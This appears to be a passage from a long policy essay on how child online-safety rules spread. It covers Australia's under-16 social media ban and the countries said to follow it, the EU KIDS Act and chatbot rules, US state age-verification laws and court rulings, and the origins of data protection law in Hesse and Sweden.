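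The last two figures measure different things. At least 39% of the children had used a platform without their own account, for example by watching videos while logged out or on a parent's account, which the Act does not forbid. By the regulator's figures, about four in ten under-16s still had accounts. Perrino and others who reported that more than 80% did confused using a platform with having an account.

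Even so, account ownership fell by only a fifth. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so if the survey is representative, about 200,000 fewer of them had accounts in the autumn than before the ban, and some 840,000 still did. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports the government's statement that platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts belonging to under-16s. Both figures can be correct, because the number of deleted accounts is a poor guide to how many children have left. One child may have had accounts on five services, stopped using two of them years ago, and opened a new one the day after losing the others.

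The *British Medical Journal* study of 408 adolescents estimated that over 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban. Random sampling error in a group of that size is only about three or four percentage points, so it cannot explain such a high figure, although an unrepresentative sample could. The regulator's larger survey also suggests that use remained high.

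Neither result shows whether children are better off, which is Haidt's question. A child who watches YouTube logged out has no direct messages and no profile to maintain, so some of the harms Haidt describes may have declined even where viewing did not. Surveys taken four months apart also cannot separate the law's effect from other changes in that period, and children may be less willing to admit having an account once they know it is prohibited. The regulator has an 11-member academic panel to advise on a longer evaluation. Flew warns that such evaluations can measure whether a policy operates as designed but overlook the social change it was meant to produce.

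The government has blamed the companies. In June 2026 it announced a bill that would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. EconoTimes' *The government is 'doubling down' on its social media ban* (2026) says the 85% figure had appeared days earlier. The bill would also let the regulator demand documents from platforms, and from the app stores and age-checking firms that can test the platforms' claims. The opposition and the Greens sent it to a Senate committee, which backed it in August, according to So's *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (2026). In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said of the commissioner, "She's now using those powers to prepare her case". Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) names Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube as the targets. The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16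 social media ban* (2026) lists five, counting Facebook and Instagram separately.

Ten months after the limit took effect, the regulator was still preparing to sue the largest platforms. Many foreign governments plan to put a similar duty on the same companies, so a court ruling on what counts as "reasonable steps" would be more useful to them than the surveys.

### The followers

The table lists the EU and ten countries that commentators often describe as following Australia. It gives the date of the latest firm information if that is from before November 2026.

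| Jurisdiction | Age limit and role of parents | Stage reached | Evidence that Australia was the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 16 for services rated high-risk; younger children may use safer ones if parents consent | In force since March 2026 | Moderate. The main regulation came four months after Australia's Act but has its own system of risk ratings |
| Malaysia | 16, no parental exemption | Start postponed to January 2027 | Strong. Howell judged it close to a clone |
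| New Zealand | 16, no parental exemption | Member's bill (February 2026) | Strongest. The bill echoes Australia's text |
| United Kingdom | 16 | Government proposal (July 2026) | Strong. "Australia-plus" is the label for the plan |
| Canada | Not settled | Under consideration (July 2026) | No text to compare |
| Brazil | Under-16s must link their accounts to a guardian's | In force since March 2026 | Weak. The design is different and a domestic scandal prompted the law |
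| Denmark | 15; the first plan let parents consent from 13 | Political agreement in November 2025 | Moderate. Politicians cited Australia but chose another age |
| France | 15 | Passed in July 2026, struck down in August; a European Commission decision is due in mid-December | Weak on content. France had already chosen 15 in a 2023 law |
| Greece | 15 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Weak. The age matches France's |
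| Spain | 16, no parental exemption | Government plan (February 2026) | Mixed. The government cites Australia but had proposed 16 in June 2024 |
| European Union | 13, with supervised accounts until 15 | Proposed in September 2026 | Good for the idea of an age limit, weak for the contents |

France and Spain show why a similar rule is poor evidence of copying. In 2023 the French parliament passed a law requiring parental consent for social media accounts below 15, but it never took effect because of doubts that it was compatible with EU law. Spain's cabinet approved a draft law with a minimum age of 16 five months before Australia's parliament voted. Australia's example may have encouraged both governments to press on, but it was not the source of their age limits.

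The UK, Canada, Brazil, France and the EU have larger economies than Australia, so only their adoption of a ban could count as a rule spreading to a larger jurisdiction. None had an Australian-style ban in force by early December 2026. Brazil's law was in force, but it lets a 14-year-old have an account under a guardian's supervision, which Australia's Act forbids.

Flew wrote in The Policymaker in July that Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, China and Brazil had adopted such measures "following Australia's lead". China's restrictions are older than Australia's, and Malaysia has postponed its own. Vietnam issued its decree, under which parents register accounts for under-16s, about three weeks before Australia's Act passed. By December, Indonesia was the only one of the five to have put into effect a measure that came after Australia's law and resembled it.

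### Howell's two objections

In February 2026 Howell argued that the "Canberra Effect" was overstated, because most of the jurisdictions said to be following Australia had only signalled that they intended to act, and because American states had acted earlier.

The first objection was accurate when she made it but is now only partly so. Since then, Indonesia has brought its limit into force, France's parliament has voted for one, Britain has announced a ban and the European Commission has published a full legal proposal, all of which are more than signals. Her point still holds for the large economies, where each announced measure must get through a court or a long legislative process before it affects teenagers.

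Howell is also right about the dates. Utah legislated in 2023 and Florida in March 2024, and the resemblance between Florida's law and South Australia's draft makes her case stronger than she presented it. But although Utah's earlier law shows that Australia did not inspire Utah, it does not show that Danish or British ministers got the idea from America, and in public they have cited Australia. Most of the American laws also relied on parental consent, and courts had blocked several of them for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, so they were of little use to foreign governments as examples.

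Unlike the states, Australia offered the example of a national government that set a firm limit without a parental exemption and kept the platforms operating. Facebook had responded to the news code in 2021 by removing news from its Australian service, but in 2025 the same company began closing teenagers' accounts a week before the law required it. On the first day, long before anyone knew whether the limit worked, ministers in other countries could learn that the companies would comply, at least formally, and that voters would not revolt.

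### Moving before the results

Denmark, France and Indonesia acted too early to have learned from the results of Australia's age limit. Denmark's governing parties and several others agreed on their plan in November 2025, a month before Australia's limit took effect. The lower house of France's parliament voted in January 2026, and Indonesia's limit began in March. The study in the *British Medical Journal* appeared in June, and the regulator's findings drew wide attention only in August.

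One reason not to wait was that restrictions appeared to be popular. Britain's consultation on children's lives online drew over 116,000 responses, and The Policymaker reports that 90% of parents supported restrictions for young people, against 19% of young people themselves. Respondents chose to take part, so these shares may not represent the public. The Commission has cited a survey in which 92% of Europeans wanted more done to protect children online, according to The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen unveils new EU law on child online safety* (2026), but a person can want more done and still oppose a ban. Even so, politicians had reason to think that parents would reward them for restrictions, and the people who would lose their accounts were too young to vote.

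An age limit is also cheap for a government. The companies pay for the age checks, and most of them are foreign.

A more respectable argument for haste is that reliable evidence on mental health would take years to collect, and a government that believes the harm is serious may reasonably prefer to act and correct the law later. This argument is weaker the more harm a mistaken law would do. An age limit makes adults prove their age too, and it cuts some children off from people who help them. In November 2026, Estonia's culture minister, Heidy Purga, told fellow EU ministers that some children find support and understanding only online, that children would get around the limits, and that a ban could create a false sense of security (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*).

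Australia's early failure has deterred few other governments, because its figures can be read in two ways. Purga takes widespread evasion as a sign that bans do not work, while Albanese thinks the companies have not tried hard enough. A government that agrees with Albanese will conclude that it needs a tougher ban, and most of the changes made by governments that followed Australia fit his reading.

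Britain is the clearest example. When its government announced a consultation in January 2026, it said ministers would visit Australia to study the policy there. Its eventual plan would ban under-16s from social media and add restrictions on what they can encounter on other services, the "plus" in "Australia-plus". These restrictions would address an obvious weakness in the Australian law, under which a child who loses an Instagram account can move to an exempt service. They would also involve the government more in deciding which features of games and messaging apps are safe.

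Malaysia chose stricter checks than Australia, and planned to make platforms verify ages against official identity documents. Australia had forbidden platforms to insist on such documents, to protect privacy. Denmark has moved towards Australia's position that parents cannot consent to an exception. Its first plan let parents consent from age 13, but by November 2026 it was asking the EU for a limit of 15 without exceptions.

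Australia has also been revising its own law, so a country that copied it in 2025 would have copied a version that Australia now regards as incomplete. In March 2026 new rules tightened the definition of a restricted platform, and the government has promised a "digital duty of care", a general obligation on services to prevent foreseeable harm. An independent review had recommended such a duty before the age limit passed.

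### The EU KIDS Act

The Commission's proposal of 17 September 2026 sorts children by age. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, sets out the tiers:

- From 3 to 12, children may use only child-friendly video services, through an account that a parent controls, for up to an hour a day.
- At 13 and 14 they may have a "mini account" on social media, which a parent manages. It has a limited number of contacts and the same daily limit.
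- From 15 they may open accounts of their own.
- Until 18 they get a restricted version of the service, without infinite scroll, night-time notifications, feeds that rely on tracking, or messages from strangers.

The largest platforms would have to submit compliance plans to the Commission and new products to an independent auditor. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, adds that the Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days and could charge the platforms the cost of supervising them. For age checks, platforms could use a free EU app that lets people prove their age without giving the platform their identity documents.

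| | Australia's Act | KIDS Act proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Age for an independent account | 16 | 15 |
| Role of parents | None | Manage accounts for children under 15 |
| Daily time limit | None | One hour until 15 |
| Design of the service | Not covered | Restrictions until 18 |
| Burden of proof | Regulator must show that a platform failed to take reasonable steps | Platform must show that its service is safe |
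| AI chatbots | Not covered | Covered |
| Maximum fine | A$49.5 million, with a plan to double it | 6% of global annual revenue |

The maximum penalties in the last row may matter most to the companies. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about US$200 billion, so 6% would be about US$12 billion. Even after doubling, Australia's maximum would equal roughly three hours of Meta's revenue, although a court could find more than one breach.

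Few of these provisions come from Australia. Stanciuc's *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (2026) reported that three days before the announcement, the Commission was still choosing between 13, the age its expert panel favoured, and 15, which France wanted. The proposal uses both. The panel had also recommended only supervised use from ages 3 to 12, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Publication of the report from the European Commission's Special Panel*. The age of 13 comes from a US federal law of 1998 that restricts the collection of data from children under 13. Most platforms responded by making 13 their minimum age worldwide, so for under-13s the EU would be enforcing a rule that the platforms already have but seldom police. Virginia and China had both used one-hour limits, in different forms, before the Commission did.

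The design rules grew out of the EU's own law. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) points out that the Digital Services Act already obliges platforms to ensure a high level of safety for minors. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on that duty. They recommend private accounts by default and changes to recommendation systems. The KIDS Act would turn much of this advice into obligations.

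The one part of the EU plan that can still be credited to Australia is the decision to limit access at all. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission left the choice of a minimum age to national governments, but a year later it proposed one for the whole Union. Capital Brief's *European Union proposes social media ban for under-13s* describes the plan as taking a cue from Australia, which is fair on that point, although several member states were also pressing for a limit.

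#### The member states respond

Ministers from the member states debated the proposal in public on 20 November 2026. Almost all welcomed its aims, and Ströbele Romero found a majority in favour of some age limit. Estonia was the only country clearly opposed. Finland was still working on its position, and six others, including Portugal and Hungary, did not say whether they supported a minimum age.

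They disagreed most about mini accounts. Austria objected that these could shift responsibility from platforms to parents. The Dutch representative argued that children whose parents give them less guidance would be at a disadvantage, and Slovenia objected that parents might have to join a platform just to supervise a child. Poland and Denmark want a plain limit of 15. Germany likes the graduated approach but has doubts about making parents prove custody. Luxembourg called the mini accounts complex and impractical, although its minister also urged swift adoption of the Act, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls For Coherent Regulatory Framework as Part of EU Kids Act* (2026).

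If the critics win, the KIDS Act will lose its most distinctive feature and be much closer to Australia's law, with a single minimum age and no parental exemption. That change would result from the ministers' own objections to the alternative, so the similarity would be weak evidence of copying.

The proposal has slowed countries that wanted to set age limits before the EU did. Member states must notify the Commission of draft rules for online services and wait for its response, a step Germany missed with its 2013 law on press publishers. The Commission has used this procedure to postpone national age limits by 12 months so they do not overlap with the KIDS Act. Austria's law cannot start until July 2027, a delay its government said it "very much regrets". Denmark wants permission to apply its own limit until the EU's takes effect, while Spain and Sweden want the right to set a higher one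 permanently. Germany is still drafting a national law.

A rule that spreads to the EU can therefore stop smaller governments from trying their own versions. A single rule is simpler for platforms and protects the common market, but it also prevents comparisons, such as between a Danish limit of 15 and an Austrian limit of 14. The EU could have learned more about what works in Europe from such a comparison than from the Australian surveys.

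### Extending age limits to chatbots

Australia's minimum age does not apply to AI chatbots, because the Act covers only services on which at least two users can interact, and a person talking to a chatbot is the only user in the conversation. The regulator has instead dealt with chatbots through industry codes, which it registered in September 2025 and which took effect in March 2026. Under these codes, providers of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, must keep minors away from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Services that allow such material must check users' ages. A 15-year-old can still use a companion chatbot if the service keeps this material out of the conversation.

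California took a different approach in October 2025, with a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Injured users can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this law and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred operators from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could rule out several foreseeable harms. He feared that the bill would amount to a ban on minors' use of the technology.

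The KIDS Act comes closer to the bill that Newsom vetoed. It would switch off AI companions for minors by default and regulate how a chatbot behaves over time, as well as what it produces. Its central duty is to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). This duty would cover general-purpose chatbots as well as specialised companion apps. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

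Roeingh asks how a company could test for a harm that may only emerge after months of use. A company can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot will produce sexual text for a 14-year-old. But it would have to follow children for a long time to find out whether a friendly tone creates dependence, and it would also need to determine whether the chatbot made children lonelier or they sought it out because they were already lonely. Australia's codes are narrower but much easier to enforce.

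There is little sign that any of the three copied another. They use different legal tools and protect children from partly different harms. All of them followed widely reported deaths of American teenagers who had confided in chatbots, which look like a common cause. In November 2025, within weeks of California's law, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 that also covered AI companions, so the idea of treating chatbots like social media was already circulating in Europe.

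### Have platforms changed elsewhere?

Major platforms have not voluntarily extended the central part of Australia's rule, the minimum age for holding an account, to other countries. None has adopted 16 as its minimum age worldwide, and they still accept users at 13 where the law does not require a higher age.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs suggests that American lawsuits could do more to change the platforms than Australian or European rules have. In March 2026 juries found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive services and that Meta had misled users about child safety. Von der Leyen has since cited a Meta settlement to argue for the KIDS Act, so the lawsuits are also influencing legislation abroad.

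Some safety features have spread across borders, but it is hard to tell which government or court prompted them. Instagram introduced its restricted "teen accounts" in September 2024, starting with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Australia was then debating its age limit, but more than 40 American states had already sued Meta over harm to young users. The messaging service Discord is a better example of a company extending a practice from a few countries to the rest. After introducing age checks in Britain and Australia, it announced in February 2026 that it would give all users worldwide teenage settings until it had reason to think they were adults. Users objected, and Discord delayed the change. Discord was exempt from Australia's minimum age, so its checks there were not a response to that rule.

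The largest change among chatbots came from Character.AI, an American service on which users talk to invented characters. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s everywhere from holding open-ended conversations. No law in Australia, California or Europe required it to go that far, but families in the United States had sued it over harm to their children, including deaths, and regulators were asking questions.

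## Age checks in American states: from Louisiana and Utah to Texas and California

In 2022 Louisiana, a state of 4.6 million people, passed a law requiring pornography websites to check that their visitors are adults. States then copied the rule from one another. Twenty-six other states now have similar rules, and just over half of Americans live in a state with one.

### How Louisiana's law works

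In 2017 Britain legislated for age checks on pornography, but it never brought the rule into force. Louisiana's law took effect on 1 January 2023. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Liability for publishers and distributors of material harmful to minors* is about two pages long and covers commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is "harmful to minors", which roughly means sexual material with no serious value for them. These sites must confirm that a visitor is at least 18 using the state's digital identity card, another government document, or "transactional data" such as mortgage, education or employment records. Whoever does the check may not keep information that identifies the visitor.

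The threshold is a share of a site's total content, so a large general platform can host far more pornography than a small specialist site and still be exempt. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), an economics paper, could use Reddit's adult forums as a comparison group partly because the state laws do not apply to them.

Louisiana's original law had no regulator and no fines. It made a site liable for damages if a minor got in, and individuals had to sue to enforce it. This saved the state money and made the law hard to block in advance, because challengers normally sue the official who enforces a law. When the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, challenged Utah's copy of the law in 2023, a judge dismissed the case because no official enforced it. Louisiana later added penalties that its attorney general could seek, of up to $5,000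 a day, or $10,000 for knowing violations.

Louisiana also had a practical advantage in LA Wallet, a state-approved app that holds a digital driving licence. Pornhub sent its Louisiana visitors to an age-checking service that used the app. According to *HB 142's Age Verification Requirements for Accessing Porn Online Raise Privacy Concerns*, the service promised that LA Wallet would share only that the user was an adult. *States' Push to Protect Kids Online Could Remake the Internet* cites the app's developer as saying that new users more than tripled to about 5,200 a day.

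### Twenty-six copies

The table gives the number of states with such a rule in force. The dates come from AVPA's *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by the age-checking industry's trade association, and the populations are census estimates for 2024.

| Date | States | Population (millions) | Share of US population | Largest states added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 | 5 | 1% | Louisiana |
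| End of 2023 | 6 | 54 | 16% | Texas, Virginia |
| End of 2024 | 15 | 94 | 28% | North Carolina, Indiana |
| End of 2025 | 25 | 169 | 50% | Florida, Ohio, Georgia |
| September 2026 | 27 | 174 | 51% | Iowa, West Virginia |

The total was still 27 states in late November 2026, according to State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)*. Twelve of the 26 states that followed Louisiana have larger populations than it does. Texas, which passed its law within six months of Louisiana's taking effect, has nearly seven times Louisiana's population.

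The evidence of borrowed text is clearer in these laws than in any of the foreign versions of Australia's age limit. Most repeat the arbitrary one-third threshold. According to AVPA's summaries, Utah, Mississippi, Texas and Montana also accept the same unusual combination of mortgage, education and employment records. Montana's law even allows a "digitized" identity card without defining it, whereas Louisiana's refers to a specific state statute. Some states changed what they borrowed. Kansas lowered the threshold to 25%, Tennessee made violations a felony, and Texas gave enforcement to its attorney general instead of private plaintiffs.

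Other states began copying the law before anyone could know what it would do. In March 2023, when the law was barely two months old, Route Fifty's *States Want to See Some Digital ID* (2023) described a "spate" of states that wanted to follow. The bill was short, the courts and the companies would bear the costs, and a legislator could present it as asking websites to check ages, as shops already did.

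Earlier advocacy had also made such laws easier to pass. Many states had adopted resolutions calling pornography a public health crisis after the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, promoted a model text. Louisiana's statute cites its legislature's own resolutions. The group welcomed the law and called for others like it. Legislators elsewhere had little need for a separate model bill on age checks, since they could copy Louisiana's.

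Few politicians wanted to vote against it. Louisiana's lower house passed the bill 96 to 1 and its senate passed it unanimously. But adoption followed party lines. All of the 27 adopting states except Virginia voted for Donald Trump in 2024. Bills elsewhere often failed without a direct vote on their merits. California's died in a senate appropriations committee in 2024, according to Ungovr (2026), a legal tracker, and an attempt to revive Minnesota's failed on a tied vote. Wisconsin's Democratic governor vetoed one in 2026.

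Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a national version of the rule, the SCREEN Act, according to The Daily Signal's *Louisiana’s Bold Action to Protect Minors From Porn*. Congress has not passed it.

### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

Most of these states acted without knowing whether the law was constitutional. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a federal law with the same purpose probably violated the First Amendment, because it burdened adults who had a right to see the material. A federal judge blocked Texas's law for similar reasons in 2023, finding that the state had less restrictive ways to protect children. An appeals court then reversed most of that decision but rejected a requirement that sites display health warnings (Tech Policy Press).

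In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the age checks by six votes to three. The majority applied "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It rejected "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive because the state must show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may require proof of age before anyone sees it, and the burden on adults is only incidental.

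The dissenters replied that the law directly burdened adults' access to lawful speech because of its content, and that four earlier decisions had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws (Federalist Society). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the test the Court applied was less strict than the one it used in 2004.

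Eighteen states already had such laws in force, so the ruling did more to protect existing copies than to prompt new ones. It may have a larger effect on laws about other subjects. Although the ruling directly covers only sexual material, Larkin and Morgan (2026), in *The State by State Push to Restrict Youth Access to Social Media*, find that it encouraged legislatures to attempt broader restrictions.

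### What users and websites did

Other states copied Louisiana's text, but few had anything like LA Wallet. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), a comparison of the state laws, counts 16 laws that explicitly mention government identity documents as a way to verify age. Many adult sites left these states rather than collect the documents. Government Technology reported that Louisiana was the only state where some sites had introduced checks, and that many blocked all visitors from other states with such laws. By February 2026 Pornhub had withdrawn from 23 states. It left Missouri because of rules issued by the state's attorney general, before a statute with the same requirements took effect in August 2026 (Kellogg (2026), in *Age verification law for porn sites now in effect in Missouri*).

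Pornhub's traffic fell by about 80% even in Louisiana, according to its owner, Aylo. The company argues that users moved to sites that ignore the law, and search data partly support this. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang, Benjamin Listyg and colleagues compared Google searches in each state that had a law with those in a mix of states that did not, weighted to match its earlier search pattern. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected from the comparison. Searches for a large rival that did not check ages were 48% higher, and those for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, were 24% higher.

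These percentages have different starting points, so they do not show how many Pornhub users went elsewhere. Google's data also measure searches rather than visits, and do not separate children from adults who dislike showing identification. The laws may have kept some children away from pornography, but nobody has measured how many. The VPN figure is more useful than the claims of firms that earn money from VPN customers. One of them, vpnMentor, reported a 1,150% rise in VPN demand in Florida within hours of Pornhub's withdrawal, but that does not show whether demand stayed high in the following months.

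Utah, one of the first states to follow Louisiana, initially had no agency to enforce its law, which cost the state almost nothing. Amendments passed in 2026 added a 2% tax on adult sites, stronger enforcement and provisions on VPNs, which are now the subject of a lawsuit. In late October the state's commerce department began demanding that sites comply (Winslow (2026), in *Utah launches crackdown on porn sites, enforcing age-verification measures*).

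### From websites to app stores

In March 2025 Utah became the first state to require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Meta, X and Snap welcomed the law, which made Apple and Google responsible for checks that other states wanted social media companies to do. Texas passed a similar law in May and Louisiana did so in June. Alabama became the fourth state in 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Children’s Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026). By June 2026 ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents app developers, had counted at least 50 such bills in the states and two in Congress.

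Texas was the first state to enforce such a law, although Utah had passed one first. The Texas law was due to start in January 2026, but a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked it in December 2025, comparing it to making every bookshop check every customer's age at the door. By then Apple and Google had already built software to pass users' age ranges to app developers (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*). The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, let the state enforce the law from late May 2026, and on 4 June ruled that Texas would probably win its appeal (Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026)). In July the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Neither Utah's nor Louisiana's law had started by then (Cobler and Nguyen's *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*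 (2026)). Louisiana has since re-enacted its law with a start date of July 2027 (Ungovr's *Louisiana* (2026)).

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of October 2025 instead lets a parent enter a child's age when setting up a phone or computer. From January 2027, the device will send apps an age bracket, such as under 13, and developers must treat it as the main evidence of the user's age. The law does not require documents proving age or parental approval of each download. Technology companies that had opposed similar bills elsewhere supported this one, while Hollywood studios worried about family members sharing streaming accounts (PYMNTS).

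California's law came seven months after Utah's and places the duty on similar companies, but most of its requirements are different. Companies facing many state bills have a reason to support the version they find easiest to follow, in the hope that other states will copy it. The software they have built for Texas also makes it cheaper to comply with the next state's law and harder to argue that compliance is impossible.

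### Britain's design code in California

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which companies had to follow from September 2021, sets standards for services that children are likely to use. It requires high privacy settings by default, limits on collecting children's data, and an assessment of the risks to children. California passed its own version in 2022. Its sponsors included 5Rights, the organisation of Beeban Kidron, the House of Lords member behind the British code. The legislature told companies that they could look to British guidance. California's economy is slightly larger than Britain's, so the rules spread to a larger jurisdiction, at least as enacted law.

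NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued before the law could take effect. A judge blocked all of it in 2023. After several more rulings, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, allowed parts of it in March 2026. *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the risk assessments and the rules on profiling, manipulative design and use of data as still blocked. The state could enforce the duty to estimate users' ages and the limits on tracking their location.

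The central problem was California's requirement that companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. A British regulator can ask for this as part of ordinary data protection work, but American judges saw it as the state requiring companies to form opinions about lawful speech and then restrict that speech.

Companies had already put some of the British code's aims into practice for American teenagers. In the weeks before they had to comply with the code, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, and Instagram began making new accounts private for under-16s. Both changes applied well beyond Britain. Members of Congress were also pressing the companies, so the code was probably not the only reason for the changes. Other states have kept trying to write design codes that courts will accept. South Carolina's,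 in force since February 2026, is the first to require annual independent audits (Inside Privacy).

### What the First Amendment lets through

| Rule | First state or country | Court decisions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks on pornography sites | Louisiana | Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in 2025 |
| Age checks and parental consent in app stores | Utah | Texas may enforce its version during the appeal |
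| Assessing and reducing risks to children | Britain | Ninth Circuit kept these parts of California's version blocked |
| Parental consent for social media accounts | Utah | A judge permanently blocked Louisiana's version in 2025; the Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to the whole of Ohio's in 2026 |
| No accounts for under-14s on platforms with addictive features | Florida | Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce it during the lawsuit |
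| Limits on personalised feeds for minors | New York | Ninth Circuit let most of California's limits stand |

Judges start by asking whether a rule depends on what the speech says, because such rules usually face a harder test. Age checks for pornography depend on content, but sexual material is an exception because minors have no right to much of it. The exception is narrow, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. A limit on autoplay applies whatever a video says, and appeals courts have recently been willing to judge such limits by an easier test.

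In early 2026 Josh Lowenthal, a member of California's state assembly, introduced AB 1709, a bill to bar under-16s from accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) describes the bill as "following the lead of Australia". The bill also proposed an e-Safety commission inspired by Australia's regulator. Howell had found in February that no American state appeared to be drawing on Australia's law, but that was no longer true within a few months.

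The assembly passed the bill by 76 votes to none. Erwin Chemerinsky, a leading constitutional scholar, then warned that its supporters were ignoring the First Amendment, which Australia does not have. Privacy and civil liberties groups also objected, and Lowenthal agreed to replace the bill's account ban. The law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 lets under-16s keep their accounts if platforms remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. A company that keeps those features must keep under-16s off its platform (CalMatters).

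California therefore kept Australia's age of 16 but changed the rules for users below it. Its rules are closer to the design rules in the European Commission's KIDS Act than to the Australian law. California also relies on the age signal from a user's device where there is one, so fewer adults should have to show identification. That could matter in court, because the *Paxton* ruling did not settle whether a state can demand proof of age from adults who want to read or post ordinary speech.

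Meta, TikTok and Google sued over California's teen social media law in November, two months before it was due to take effect (Lecher 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). They argue that choosing and arranging posts is protected speech. A district judge had rejected similar arguments in August, according to EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law (*Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*).

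A federal under-16 limit would face the same constitutional objections, since the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. The bill that Larkin and Morgan call the most notable federal effort would bar only children under 13, and they found that it had not advanced since a Senate committee approved it in 2025. Florida's ban on accounts for under-14s is a better test of whether the United States could adopt an Australian-style limit. If the Supreme Court eventually upholds it, other states could copy it with much less legal risk. If the Court accepts only limits on design, they are more likely to copy California.

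## Data protection: from Hesse and Sweden to the EU and the world

Louisiana's age checks spread across half of America in about three years. Data protection law took 25 years to spread from the German state of Hesse to the European Union, but it then reached most of the world. Its spread to the EU is the clearest case of small jurisdictions setting a rule for a much larger one.

### Hesse and Sweden start separately

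Hesse had about 5.4 million people in 1970. Its government was keen on computers, and in December 1969 it set up a network of computing centres for the state and its municipalities. Six months later it proposed a law to limit the risks, and the state parliament passed it on 7 October 1970. The Compendium of Cultural Policies & Trends calls it the world's first data protection law.

The Act covered only the state's public bodies. They had to protect stored data from unauthorised access, and parliament elected an independent commissioner to check that they did. The commissioner could demand information from any agency and take up citizens' complaints, but could not give orders. The commissioner's first annual report (Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht*, 1972) gives two reasons for leaving out private companies: a state rule might have conflicted with federal law,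 and companies could easily have avoided a rule that stopped at the state border. Legislators knew the law was incomplete, but preferred passing it to waiting for a perfect law that would come too late.

Other German states were soon working on bills. Christian Democrats in Rhineland-Palatinate introduced one on the day Hesse passed its law, so they can't have copied the finished Act, but they could have seen Hesse's draft, which had been public since June. Their bill would have given people a right to see the data held on them, which Hesse's law did not. Bills in Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia shared provisions with one in the federal parliament. West Germany, which had about eleven times Hesse's population, brought its federal law into effect in January 1978. That law covered private companies, which Hesse had been unable to regulate.

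Sweden's data protection law grew out of a dispute over the 1970 census. The state had computerised its population records early, and because official documents are public in Sweden, companies could buy the data. When the census forms went out in October 1970, critics on the left and the right attacked them, although the questions had hardly changed since 1965. The public may have been calmer. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) reports a survey in which only 13% of people had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, though the office that ran the census also ran the survey. In April 1973, parliament passed the Data Act, which required anyone who wanted to keep a computer file of personal data to get permission from a new Data Inspection Board.

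Sweden does not seem to have copied Hesse. A Swedish committee had been studying computers and public records since April 1969, and Ilshammar writes that it had no international examples to work from. That was true when it started, but Hesse's law was more than a year and a half old by the time the committee reported. Still, Sweden's licences had no counterpart in Hesse, and the Hessian commissioner's 1972 survey of other countries covered the United States, Britain, Canada and France, but not Sweden. Both governments were responding to their own rapid computerisation and to an American debate about privacy that had reached Europe, helped by Alan Westin's book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967).

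### From national laws to a convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, turned these experiments into shared rules. Its ministers adopted principles for private databases in 1973 and for public ones in 1974. Within five years, five small members (Austria, Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden) and two larger ones (France and West Germany) had general data protection laws.

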